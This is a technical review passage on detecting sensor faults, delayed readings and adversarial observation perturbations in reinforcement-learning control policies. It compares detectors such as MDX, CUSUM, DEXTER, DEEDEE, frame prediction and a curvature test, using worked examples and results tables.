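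| Perturbation in Breakout | Accuracy, plain fit | Accuracy, robust fit | TPR − FPR, plain fit | TPR − FPR, robust fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | 51.6% | 63.2% | 3.2 points | 26.4 points |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.001 | 88.3% | 90.8% | 76.6 points | 81.6 points |
| Frames from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% | 0.8 points | 81.2 points |

Both versions detect the attack well, although a person could not see it. The plain fit does no better than chance on frames from another game, which a person would spot at once. Both versions do poorly on noise of 0.02, which hardly changes the feature vector. The order of difficulty is nearly the reverse of a human observer's, as one might expect of a method that uses the feature vector rather than the image itself.

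With the robust fit, one detector catches two of the three perturbations in this game but detects noise poorly. Noise of about this size barely affected Kos and Song's Pong policy, so this weakness matters mainly to an operator who wants early warning of a failing camera.

The robust fit does not succeed with foreign frames for every pair of games. When the policy played Asterix and the foreign frames came from SpaceInvaders, the preprint reports an accuracy of 46.4%, which is worse than guessing. The TPR must have been 7.2 points below the FPR, so the detector flagged a smaller share of SpaceInvaders frames than of Asterix frames. One possible explanation is that a network that has learned to respond to the shapes in Asterix may respond weakly to everything in SpaceInvaders, and a weak response could lie near the middle of the normal feature vectors. This would account for an accuracy below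 50%, which a merely insensitive detector would produce only by chance.

The preprint reports different accuracies for some identical settings in different tables, so small differences in these results deserve little weight. The 2.5-point gap between the two fits on the attack may not be meaningful, but the 40-point gap on Asterix frames is too large to dismiss for this reason.

A balanced set also makes the detector look more useful than it would be in operation, where perturbed steps are rare. By the table's figures, the robust fit would have a TPR of 86.6% on the attack at an FPR of 5%. If an attacker perturbed one step in a thousand, only about one alarm in 59 would be correct.

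### Does the threshold deliver the promised false-alarm rate?

The chi-squared argument applies to the distance between an observation and the mean for its own action, whereas MDX uses the smallest distance over all actions. The smallest distance can't exceed the distance to the observation's own action, so the test is conservative, meaning that clean observations cross the threshold no more often than the rate given in the table.

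An example with one feature shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 for one action and 2 for another, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If a clean observation is compared only with its own action's mean, it raises a false alarm when it lies more than 1.96 from that mean, which happens 5% of the time, half on each side. If it is compared with both means, nearly every observation of the first action above 1.96 passes because it is close to the second action's mean. The same happens to low values of the second action. The FPR falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the TPR falls too, because perturbed observations close to the other action's mean also pass. Atari games offer up to 18 actions, several of which may have the same effect, so such overlap seems likely.

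All this assumes that the feature vectors are Gaussian and that the fitted mean and covariance are correct. The result for SpaceInvaders frames suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails in practice. The TPR there is 7.2 points below the FPR, and a TPR cannot be negative, so the FPR must be at least 7.2%. A conservative test with a nominal level of 5% would have an FPR of at most 5%, apart from sampling error in the test set.

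Estimation error alone could explain this. When the mean and covariance are computed from a limited sample, they fit it too closely, so new clean observations appear farther from the mean than they should. For 50 exactly Gaussian features fitted on 500 independent frames per action, Hotelling's formula puts about 16% of new clean frames above the 5% threshold. With 5,000 frames per action, it puts 5.7% above. Consecutive game frames are far from independent, so 5,000 recorded frames may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

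Taking the minimum over actions lowers the FPR and estimation error raises it, but the two effects may not cancel. A threshold set from held-out clean scores, as in the conformal version, corrects for both, so an operator with enough clean recordings has little reason to use the table.

### Why does the robust fit win on clean data?

A robust fit is meant to resist contaminated data, but in the preprint it also does better when the fitting data are clean. One explanation is that clean feature vectors are not Gaussian. Most frames of Breakout show ordinary play, but a few show rarer moments, such as just after the player loses a ball. These rare frames are legitimate, but they stretch the ordinary covariance estimate in many directions, and foreign frames may fit inside the stretched region. The robust fit leaves out the rare frames and so describes ordinary play more tightly.

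If so, part of the improvement may come from the threshold and not from a better score. A smaller covariance makes every distance larger, for clean and perturbed observations alike, while the chi-squared threshold stays the same. Suppose the plain fit gives clean frames squared distances between 35 and 50 and foreign frames between 55 and 65. All of them lie below the threshold of 67.5, so the detector catches nothing and its accuracy is 50%. If a smaller covariance increases every squared distance by 30%, the clean frames reach at most 65 and the foreign frames start at 71.5, so the accuracy rises to 100%. The AUROC is 1 in both cases, because every foreign frame scores higher than every clean frame with either covariance.

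Something similar could be true of the real results, with the robust fit raising more false alarms. Its 90.8% accuracy on the attack allows an FPR of up to 18.4%, which would be 92 false alarms in a clean run of 500 steps. The plain fit's FPR could be far lower. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a result that Zhang, Sun and colleagues report. Accuracy penalises a false alarm as heavily as a missed perturbation, so the robust fit could not have scored well just by raising more alarms. It must separate foreign frames from clean ones well at the threshold it uses. The accuracies don't show whether the plain fit would also do so with a lower threshold. A fair comparison would set both thresholds on held-out clean frames to give the same FPR, then compare the TPRs.

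### Using the detector during training

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also apply the method while the policy is still learning. A bad observation does more lasting damage at this stage because it misleads one action and also enters the data the policy learns from. A detector can flag such observations so that the learning algorithm leaves them out. The journal version covers both this online setting and the offline one, in which the policy is already fixed.

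Detection is harder in this setting because the policy is still learning, so the detector needs refitting on recent observations. Those observations contain the outliers it is looking for, but the robust fit was designed for such data. As a Breakout policy learns to clear more bricks, it reaches screens that its earlier versions never reached. A detector fitted to the earlier screens could discard the experience that the policy needs to learn from next.

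Refitting can also go wrong without any outliers if the detector learns only from observations it has accepted. With one Gaussian feature and clean data, a detector that discards the outermost 5% and refits on the rest underestimates the spread. Its FPR on fresh clean data rises to about 8.8% after one round and 11.3% after two. Discarding data may do little damage compared with a strong attack, but someone who trains a policy in a clean simulator would get more false positives and no benefit.

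### Beyond Atari, and beyond single observations

The method is meant for real machines, so Atari frames are an odd test of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in the journal version that it also works in the control tasks and driving scenarios.

Many machines, however, have continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, so there are no action groups to which one could fit separate Gaussians. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) builds on MDX but measures the distance in a learned representation of the physical system's observations, outside the policy network, which requires no grouping by action. The result determines whether the learned policy or another controller is in charge. Because this representation doesn't depend on what the policy has learned to ignore, it might help detect perturbations that barely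 change the policy's own features. But using it gives up the link between the feature vector and the action, and with it the argument that a harmful perturbation must change the features.

Müller and colleagues object that methods of this type check each observation separately, so they cannot detect delays or many engine faults, whichever representation they use. They also find the attacker in these experiments unrealistic, because he needs direct access to the observations and to the policy's gradients. Someone with that much access to the software might also be able to switch off the detector.

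These blind spots come less from the Mahalanobis distance than from relying on any single score. Mittag and colleagues found that detectors' performance varies strongly with the type of anomaly, so an operator may need several scores. False alarms add up if each score has its own threshold, but the operator can avoid this by converting each score to a p-value, taking the smallest at every step, and using clean runs to set one threshold on that smallest value. The overall FPR is then 5% by construction, as long as the clean runs are representative.

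How much sensitivity this loses depends on how often the detectors' false alarms coincide. If they are independent, each of the three detectors again gets an FPR of about 1.7%, and the comparison with the general detector doesn't change. If they always coincide, each detector keeps its full 5%. Detectors that use the same feature vectors probably fall in between. The smallest p-value also shows which detector reacted, which gives the operator a first idea of whether to clean the lens or look for an intruder.

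## How are random noise and sensor faults detected?

A noisy reading often looks like a clean one, so a detector that scores each observation separately can miss a failing sensor for a whole run. MDX had this problem with faint noise on Atari frames. Most detectors for sensor faults therefore combine evidence from many steps.

### How much evidence one step provides

Suppose a transition model predicts one of the lander's readings. In clean runs, its prediction error, divided by the error's usual standard deviation, follows a standard normal distribution. An alarm that goes off whenever this normalized error exceeds 1.96 in either direction has an FPR of 5%. If a fault adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the normalized error, the variance rises from 1 to 1.25, and the alarm goes off on 8.0% of steps. An operator could easily mistake the increase from 5% to 8.0% for chance.

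The evidence in a single error e is the logarithm of how much more probable that error is with the noise than without it. In this example it works out as

$$\ln \frac{p_1(e)}{p_0(e)} = 0.1\,e^2 - 0.112,$$

where $p_1$ is the noisy distribution and $p_0$ the clean one. The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds in favour of the noise by about 2.7. An error of 3 provides 0.79 nats, while an error of 0 counts slightly against the noise. The average over noisy steps is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

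$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.25 - 1 - \ln 1.25) = 0.0134 \text{ nats}.$$

The fewer false alarms an operator accepts, the more evidence a detector needs. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies this theory to the output of language models, gives the classical bound. To keep false alarms at least γ steps apart on average, the detector must gather about ln γ nats of evidence, so its average delay cannot be much shorter than ln γ / D. For γ = 1,000, that is 6.9 nats, or about 510 steps, which is longer than the 500-step maximum for a LunarLander run in OOD-RL-Bench.

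More channels shorten the wait. If all eight readings have the same noise and their errors are independent, the evidence adds up, and 64 steps are enough. Stronger noise shortens it much further:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Single-step alarm rate | Steps needed, one channel | Steps needed, eight channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0% | about 510 | about 64 |
| 1 | 16.6% | about 45 | about 6 |
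| 2 | 38.1% | about 6 | about 1 |

For weak noise, D shrinks with the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation multiplies the detection delay by up to 16. Any detector will therefore be slow to detect the early stages of a gradual sensor failure.

These figures assume that errors are independent between channels and from one step to the next. If all eight channels had identical errors, they would provide no more evidence than one. Dependence can also help. If two altimeters normally agree closely, noise in either one shows up immediately as a disagreement between them. Successive prediction errors are rarely fully independent, because a noisy reading distorts the error at its own step and is then fed into the model, where it distorts the next prediction.

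### Adding up the evidence with a cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, often shortened to CUSUM, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the anomaly score lies above its normal level. Mittag and colleagues write it as

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \nu - k),$$

where $x_t$ is the score at step t, ν its average in clean runs and k a small allowance. On clean steps the total tends to fall back to zero, because k makes the average contribution negative. A lasting fault makes the average contribution positive, and the total climbs until it reaches the threshold.

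In the following run, the clean average is 1.0 and the allowance is 0.3, so each step adds its score minus 1.3. The fault begins at step 7.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

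With a threshold of 1.5, the alarm comes at step 10, a delay of three steps, with no false alarms. Any threshold on the single scores that catches the fault would also raise a false alarm at step 4, because that clean step has the highest score of the run, 2.1.

If the distribution of the faulty scores is known, the best quantity to add up is the log-likelihood ratio of faulty to clean. In the noise example, each step contributes $0.1e^2 - 0.112$ nats, which averages −0.012 on clean steps and +0.013 on noisy ones. According to *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024), a threshold of ln γ keeps false alarms at least γ steps apart on average, and for large γ the delay approaches the lower bound of ln γ / D, where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the fault. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) cites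 a stronger 1986 result by Moustakides that this method has the shortest worst-case delay of all methods with the same average time between false alarms. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that the worst-case delay is the average delay after the least favourable possible data before the fault.

An operator seldom knows the faulty distribution, and a detector designed for the wrong one can miss the fault. A cumulative sum designed for noise of standard deviation 2 would fall by 0.3 nats per step on average under noise of 0.5, so it would hardly ever detect it. One designed for noise of 0.5 would still detect noise of 2, though in about 18 steps instead of six. Designing for the weakest fault that matters therefore seems sensible.

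How well a cumulative sum works also depends on the score it adds up. The version that Mittag and colleagues tested in six simulated tasks adds up the readings' deviations from their averages in clean runs. But a lander is above its average height for the first part of every descent, so the sum grows in clean runs too, and the threshold has to be higher to allow for this. If the transition model is good, its prediction errors don't stay above or below their average for long in clean runs. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), an early study of seven simulated control tasks, applied the cumulative sum to the prediction errors of a recurrent network.

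### Statistics over a rolling window

A detector can also combine evidence over a rolling window of recent steps. Mittag and colleagues use such a window to compute each reading's mean, its spread and the differences between successive values.

The differences between neighbouring readings are especially useful for detecting noise on a smooth signal. Suppose the lander's height falls from 1.4 to 0 by about 0.01 per step, and the altimeter develops noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each reading is still an ordinary height, but the differences now have a standard deviation of 0.07, seven times the normal change per step.

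A longer window estimates the variance of the prediction error more precisely but responds more slowly to a fault. In the earlier example, the noise raised that variance from 1 to 1.25. An estimate from ten clean steps has a standard deviation of 0.45, which is too large for a rise of 0.25 to stand out. With 100 steps the standard deviation is 0.14, so the rise begins to show, but ten steps after the fault starts, 90 of the 100 steps in the window are still clean. A cumulative sum avoids the choice of window length because it has no fixed window.

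### Why correlated noise escapes a step-by-step check

A rolling window can also reveal a pattern in the noise. Real sensors always have some noise, and the detector learns it as part of normal operation. Nasvytis and colleagues asked whether detectors would flag a change if this noise stayed the same size but became correlated over time.

A one-step prediction model can completely fail to detect noise whose successive values are related. In the simplest test, the observation is a single number that consists only of noise. A model trained on independent noise always predicts the average, because the next value is unpredictable. The prediction error is then the noise value itself, and its distribution is the same whether or not successive values are related.

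The evidence is there, however, for a detector that compares successive values. If each value depends on the previous one with the earlier coefficient of φ = 0.95, the correlation provides

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \ln(1 - 0.95^2) = 1.16 \text{ nats}$$

per step. Six steps are enough to gather 6.9 nats, the same as for independent noise of standard deviation 2. A detector that looks at the values one at a time gathers nothing, however long it waits, and a cumulative sum of its scores doesn't help.

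Nasvytis and colleagues also tested noise in which each value depends on the value two steps earlier. Neighbouring values are then uncorrelated, so even comparing each reading with the previous one doesn't reveal the noise, and the detector needs a window of at least three steps.

### How DEXTER works

Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER to detect such noise without assuming which statistic a fault will change. It computes 794 statistics over a window of ten steps, including the minimum and maximum, the number of peaks, the correlation between values at different time lags, and the strength of different frequencies.

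An isolation forest then scores the statistics. It consists of many random trees built from clean data. Each tree splits the data in two by picking a statistic and a random cutting point between its lowest and highest values, and repeats this until the points are separated. Unusual points take few cuts to isolate. For example, if all values lie between 0 and 1 except for one at 10, a single random cut between 0 and 10 has a 90% chance of isolating the outlier. The anomaly score therefore depends on the average number of cuts. DEXTER fits one forest for each number in the observation and averages their scores.

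Because DEXTER averages the scores, a failure in one of the lander's eight sensors changes the final score by only an eighth as much as it changes that sensor's own score. Each forest also receives only a single channel, so DEXTER cannot detect when two channels no longer agree. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noise correlated across channels.

A variant, DEXTER+C, feeds the score into a cumulative sum with no allowance k. Its threshold is set from the highest total in each held-out clean episode and is meant to let only 1% of clean episodes raise an alarm. In the published pseudocode, the total can fall below zero during calibration but not during operation. If clean scores were independent, this mismatch would cause false alarms in about 2% of clean episodes instead of 1%.

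### What the DEXTER experiments found

Besides the noise-only test, Nasvytis and colleagues used three simulated tasks: Cartpole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and Reacher (moving a robot arm to a target). They chose three noise levels, which reduced the reward of a policy trained with them by about 1%, 25% and 50%. For each level, they trained a policy with independent noise until its performance settled. During each test episode, the noise became correlated at a random step and stayed correlated until the end. The policy acted on the noisy observations, so the tests include the feedback that altered recordings leave out.

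They compared DEXTER with PEDM, Haider and colleagues' transition model, and with two statistical methods for detecting change points in several data streams at once: OCD, by Chen and colleagues, and a method by Chan. Aljaafari and colleagues later ran DEEDEE, their two-statistic detector, on some of the same tests. The table gives the AUROC for noise added to the observations, at the medium level for the three control tasks. In each cell, the first figure is for noise that depends on the previous step and the second is for noise that depends on the step before that.

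| Test | OCD | Chan | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.83 | – |
| Cartpole | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.89 |
| Acrobot | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.91 | – |
| Reacher | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.80 |

PEDM performs at chance on the noise-only test, as the argument above predicts. In Reacher, it detects noise that depends on the previous step but not noise that skips a step. This also fits the argument, because PEDM's error involves only two successive observations. The statistical methods mainly detect changes in the mean, which stays the same here. Nasvytis and colleagues report that these methods usually raised an alarm within the first few steps of an episode, often before there was anything to detect.

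In the noise-only test, DEXTER+C took an average of 20 steps to raise an alarm with one-step correlation and 28 with two-step correlation. PEDM with the same cumulative sum never raised an alarm in time. If the coefficient was 0.95, an ideal detector given that value would need about nine steps at a similarly strict false-alarm rate. DEXTER+C took two to three times as long, but it had no advance information about the anomaly.

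The results in Reacher are weaker. With medium noise that skips a step, DEXTER+C took 197 steps, close to the limit of about 200. When the researchers added the noise to the state instead of the observation, DEXTER's AUROC in Reacher was between 0.51 and 0.70.

The AUROC figures also somewhat overstate how well the detectors perform. Nasvytis and colleagues say in the appendix that they report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a detector gets the same credit whether its score rises or falls when the fault begins. An operator would have to know the direction in advance, or set a threshold on both sides and accept more false alarms.

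A detector that must wait for a window to fill is at a disadvantage when a fault is obvious. On severe changes to Cartpole's actions and physics, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.90 or more and, with a cumulative sum, detected the change within three steps. DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.71, and DEXTER+C took 50 steps or more to detect the change. DEXTER usually did better than PEDM on minor changes. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both kinds of detector together.

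### Why two statistics can be enough

Aljaafari and colleagues found it surprising that DEEDEE detects correlated noise, since neither of its two statistics was designed to measure correlation. Both seem to measure it indirectly. For example, if the noise has a variance of 1 and the values are independent, they largely cancel out over a window of ten steps, and the window's mean has a standard deviation of 0.32. With φ = 0.95, the values tend to fall on the same side of zero, and the standard deviation of the mean rises to 0.92.

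The other statistic depends on the sum of squared differences between the latest value and the nine before it. This sum averages 18 for independent values and 3.9 for correlated ones. So the change affects both statistics strongly, whereas in DEXTER it may be hard to detect among hundreds of statistics that hardly change. Using both statistics also worked better than using either alone. In Cartpole with light one-step noise, the AUROC was 0.90 for the pair, 0.80 for the mean and 0.70 for the other statistic.

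The comparison may slightly favour DEEDEE. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned the width of its similarity measure on 100 validation episodes, while DEXTER has no such setting. If those episodes contained the correlated noise, DEEDEE was tuned using some information about the fault.

DEEDEE needs less computation than DEXTER, which could matter in operation. When Mittag and colleagues retested DEXTER, it took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step, depending on the number of channels. A controller that runs 100 times a second has only 10 milliseconds for all its computation in each step.

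In the same retest, DEXTER+C raised its alarms after 132 steps on average, compared with 46 for plain DEXTER. But the threshold for DEXTER+C was far stricter. It was set from the highest total in each clean episode, while plain DEXTER's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of clean steps, or dozens per run. The difference in alarm times therefore doesn't show that adding up evidence slows detection.

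### Dropped, frozen and miscalibrated readings

Many sensor faults add no noise. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues imitate dropped readings by setting each number to zero at random, with a probability of up to 80% per step. A dropped reading appears as a sudden jump to exactly zero and back. Even at a tenth of full severity (a probability of 8%), about 39% of the lander's steps in flight contain at least one false zero among the six position and motion readings. The two leg flags are already zero in flight, so dropping them has no visible effect. The same holds for any reading that is normally close to zero, such as the tilt of an upright craft.

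Danesh and Fern studied a sensor that fails and returns zero from then on. Its readings jump once and then stay flat. The spread within a rolling window falls to zero, so a detector that reacts only to unusually large values could miss the flat part.

They also multiplied readings by a constant, which was 3 for the lander, to imitate a sensor that has lost its calibration. The readings remain smooth and may stay within their normal range, but they no longer fit the other channels. For example, a falling craft would seem to lose height three times as fast as its velocity reading implies. A transition model can detect this mismatch, whereas a detector that treats each channel separately can detect the fault only once a value is abnormal.

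Danesh and Fern simulated a drifting sensor with noise that starts very small and grows. One-step prediction has difficulty detecting this drift because the early errors are tiny. They found that predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped, but delayed detection by at least that many steps. Averaged over all the faults they tested, the longer predictions made little difference.

The easiest fault to see is not necessarily the most harmful. In a LunarLander experiment, a policy averaged 214 points without faults and 186 with independent noise. Its average fell to 148 with miscalibration, 129 with drift and 124 with a dead sensor. The experimenters deliberately kept the faults mild enough that the craft would not crash at once.

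### Shuffled channels

OOD-RL-Bench also shuffles the values within each of several channels, from the start of the fault to the end of the run. Every value is still a real sensor reading, and each channel's average and spread over the whole period are unchanged. But a smooth signal becomes jagged, and a height reading no longer matches the velocity in the same observation. If neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.95, shuffling makes the typical change between steps about 4.5 times as large, so rolling-window statistics detect the fault almost immediately.

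A cumulative sum of the readings' deviations from their average can shrink when a fault shuffles the readings, even though the method treats a large sum as the sign of a fault. In clean runs, a reading stays above or below its average for long stretches, so the sum grows. Shuffling breaks up these stretches, and the deviations cancel. This probably explains why the method did worse than chance at detecting shuffled readings when Mittag and colleagues tested it.

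Mittag and colleagues use the shuffling to represent interference between sensors, or software that confuses one reading with another. A real mix-up might be harder to detect. If two cables were swapped, both channels would remain smooth after the swap, and only their relation to each other and to the actions would be wrong.

### Why a delayed reading looks normal

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, describes an observation delay of τ steps as

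$$o_t = s_{t-\tau}.$$

When observations are delayed by τ steps, the agent receives the system's true state from τ steps earlier. Any check on a single observation passes it, because it was correct at that time. Two successive delayed observations also look normal, because they are two successive true states, and so does a whole window once it contains only delayed readings.

The start of the delay is an exception. When a five-step delay begins, the stream jumps back five steps and repeats the last five observations exactly, so a falling lander seems to jump upwards and then fall through the same heights again. A detector that checks for jumps or exact repetitions can catch the delay only at this point, and it may miss it if the delay builds up gradually.

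After that, the delay can be detected only from the actions. Each change between delayed observations results from an action taken τ steps earlier, but the log pairs it with the current action. In LunarLander, for example, if the main engine has just fired but the craft's reported fall does not slow until five steps later, a transition model that uses the action will mispredict the next observation. Mittag and colleagues found that, in this environment, a transition model without the action did little better than chance at detecting delayed readings, and that including the action helped. The signal is weak because the policy often repeats the same action for several steps, which makes the old and current actions identical.

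These tests delayed the readings only in existing recordings. In a live run, the policy would act on old data and tend to correct too late and too much. A rolling-window detector could pick up the resulting oscillation, but by then the delay would already be affecting the flight.

The survey also covers delays that vary over time, lost data packets and sensors that update at different moments. A delay in only one sensor should be easier to detect than a delay in all of them, because the delayed readings do not match the others. If the sensor records when it took each reading, the software can check the reading's age without a statistical detector.

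## How are adversarial perturbations detected?

An adversarial perturbation can be far weaker than ordinary sensor noise and still change the policy's action, so its size is of little use for detection. Most attack detectors instead use its effects on the policy. The action no longer fits the recent past, the network responds unusually to further small changes, and the order of the actions shifts over an episode. The best-known of these detectors date from 2017 to 2023 and were tested mainly on Atari games.

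### Comparing the policy's action with a prediction

A video game changes little in a fifteenth of a second. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame from the preceding frames and actions. Their detector runs the policy twice, once on the frame $x_t$ that it received and once on the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$, and compares the action probabilities:

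$$D_t = \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid x_t) - \pi(a \mid \hat{x}_t) \right|$$

Suppose a Pong policy has three actions: up, stay and down. It gives them probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5% on the predicted frame, and 5%, 5% and 90% on the received frame. The score is 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.85 = 1.70, close to the maximum of 2. If the received frame were clean and the policy gave 80%, 12% and 8% on it, the score would be only 0.10.

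The detector compares actions because comparing pixels would probably fail. Lin and colleagues tested attacks that change each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicted frames are seldom that accurate. Prediction errors in the background usually don't change the action, though. The detector misses any perturbation that doesn't affect the action probabilities, but such a perturbation does no harm at that step.

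The past frames may contain perturbations too. Lin and colleagues argue that these perturbations should hardly affect the prediction, because the attacker computed them to mislead the policy, not the predictor.

The experiments used policies trained on five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man) with deep Q-learning, which teaches a network to estimate Q-values. The predictor was trained on a million frames per game, recorded while the agent took a random action 30% of the time. The attacks were FGSM and two methods that refine a perturbation over many iterations. Each step had a 50% chance of being attacked, and an attack counted as a positive only if it changed the agent's action. According to the paper, counting failed attacks as well could have made the results look unreasonably good.

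In all five games, frame prediction did better than three detectors designed for single images. Lin and colleagues compare the detectors by their precision (the share of alarms that are correct) at each level of recall (another name for the TPR). As with MDX, far fewer alarms would be correct if attacks were rare.

When the researchers repeated the Pong test with predictors saved at six stages of training, the more accurate predictors detected attacks better. They consider the method suitable for games and controlled indoor settings, where an accurate predictor is feasible, but not yet for the outside world.

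Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, rebuilt the frame-prediction method and found that its success depended on the kind of attack. They let the policy act on the predicted frame after each alarm, so the final score measures detection and response together. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and at 0.01 per pixel every attack they tried reduced the unprotected policy to about −20 or −21. With frame prediction, the policy scored a perfect 21 against FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for every frame. Four other attacks reuse one perturbation for many frames. The policy roughly tied its games against two of these but still lost nearly every point against the other two.

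Perturbations meant for the policy can also defeat the prediction check. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) studies attacks aimed at learned predictors and shows that altered observations can mislead them.

A detector can depend less on a learned predictor by using the known mechanics of the machine. *ActFovea* (2026) does this for robot policies that act on camera images and verbal instructions. It estimates how the image should have changed from the robot's joint positions and recent actions, then compares that estimate with what the camera delivers. The disturbances it covers include delayed and frozen images.

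### Acting on the predicted observation

An agent that detects a suspicious observation in the middle of a task must still choose an action, whereas an image classifier can reject a suspicious image. Lin and colleagues let the agent act on the predicted frame whenever the detector raises an alarm. They varied the share of attacked steps from none to all, and the policies kept much of their score even when a large share was attacked. Taking a random action after each alarm worked much worse.

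*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses a recurrent autoencoder to detect attacks. This network compresses a sequence of observations and then reconstructs it. It learns from clean runs only and raises an alarm when any reading differs too much from its reconstruction. A second autoencoder, the denoiser, then estimates the true observation for the policy. The researchers trained the denoiser by adding attacks to recordings of clean runs, which avoided the falls that attacking a running robot could cause.

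They tested the detector and denoiser on five simulated robots that hop, walk or run. In clean runs, the detector classified at least 95% of steps correctly, and the policies kept at least 91% of their reward. The detector missed fewer than 4% of attacks. The denoiser's success varied more. For one humanoid policy, a second network trained to lower the policy's reward cut it to 585. The defence restored the reward to 5,130, close to the 5,438 the policy earned in clean runs. For one four-legged robot, the defence raised the reward under another attack from −157 to only 1,042, compared with 5,538 in clean runs.

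Replacing a suspicious observation with a poor substitute can do more damage than the attack. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested a simple detector that compares each observation with recent ones and replaces any suspicious observation with the last clean one. Their score is the policy's total return over attack strengths from 0 to 0.05, divided by that of an unattacked policy, so 1 means no loss. On LunarLander, a policy trained with deep Q-learning and attacked with FGSM scored 0.79 without a defence and −2.02 with the detector.

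Under two other attacks, the policy with the detector scored −2.02 and −2.03. Since the score hardly depended on the attack, the replacements probably caused the crashes. A lander's readings change at every step, so a policy that keeps receiving an old observation cannot control the descent. In a highway driving simulator, the same detector barely affected a policy trained with the same algorithm. An operator should therefore test the detector and the response together, in both clean and attacked runs.

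Even a perfect replacement can come too late, because removing a perturbation does not return a robot to the state it would have reached without it (*Beyond Patch Removal*, 2026).

### Measuring how the network responds to a further change

The curvature detector in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) makes a small change of its own to the observation and checks whether the policy responds as expected from its gradient. It needs neither past frames nor a predictor.

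Let $a^*$ be the action that the policy prefers for the received observation s. The cost $J(s') = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s')$ is low wherever the policy is confident in that action. The detector moves the observation by a small step η and measures how far the new cost departs from a straight-line extrapolation:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \left[ J(s) + \nabla J(s) \cdot \eta \right], \qquad \eta = \epsilon \, \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J(s))}{\lVert \nabla J(s) \rVert_2}$$

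For example, suppose the cost at s is 0.10 and extrapolating along the gradient gives 0.16 after the step. If the actual cost is 0.11, then $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.05, so the cost curves downward. If the actual cost is 0.15, $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.01 and the cost is nearly straight. Clean observations generally give clearly negative values, and attacked ones give higher values. The detector raises an alarm when $\mathcal{L}$ is more than a set number of standard deviations from its clean average. The calculation takes one gradient and two evaluations of the policy network, so it can run at every step.

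Why should an attack change the curvature? Suppose the attacker wants a particular wrong action and also wants to stay close to the true observation $s_0$. He then looks for the observation that minimises

$$f(s) = J(s) + \tfrac{c}{2} \lVert s - s_0 \rVert^2,$$

where J is now the cost of the wrong action and c sets how much distance matters. At a local minimum, f cannot curve downward in any direction. The distance term curves upward by exactly c in every direction, so J can curve downward by at most c. If it curved down more sharply, a slightly different perturbation would have served the attacker better.

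No such limit applies to a clean observation, because training adjusts the network's weights over many observations, not the pixels of any one of them. The detector doesn't need to know which wrong action the attacker wanted. If the attack succeeded, the policy now prefers that action, so both cost functions are the same.

The argument assumes that the attacker has reached a local minimum of f. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks violate this assumption, since many minimise something else or stop early. They tested six attacks on policies for seven Atari games, with the threshold set to give an FPR of 1%. The table shows the TPR of their detector and, for comparison, the average TPR of a 2019 detector that Roth and colleagues designed for image classifiers. The averages are calculated from the per-game results.

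| Attack | Lowest of seven games | Average | Highest | Average of the 2019 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% | 62% |
| FGSM with momentum | 91.0% | 98.3% | 100% | 68% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5% | 96.4% | 100% | 71% |
| DeepFool | 86.0% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 43% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.3% | 85.5% | 98.8% | 4% |
| Elastic net | 68.7% | 80.0% | 94.3% | 10% |

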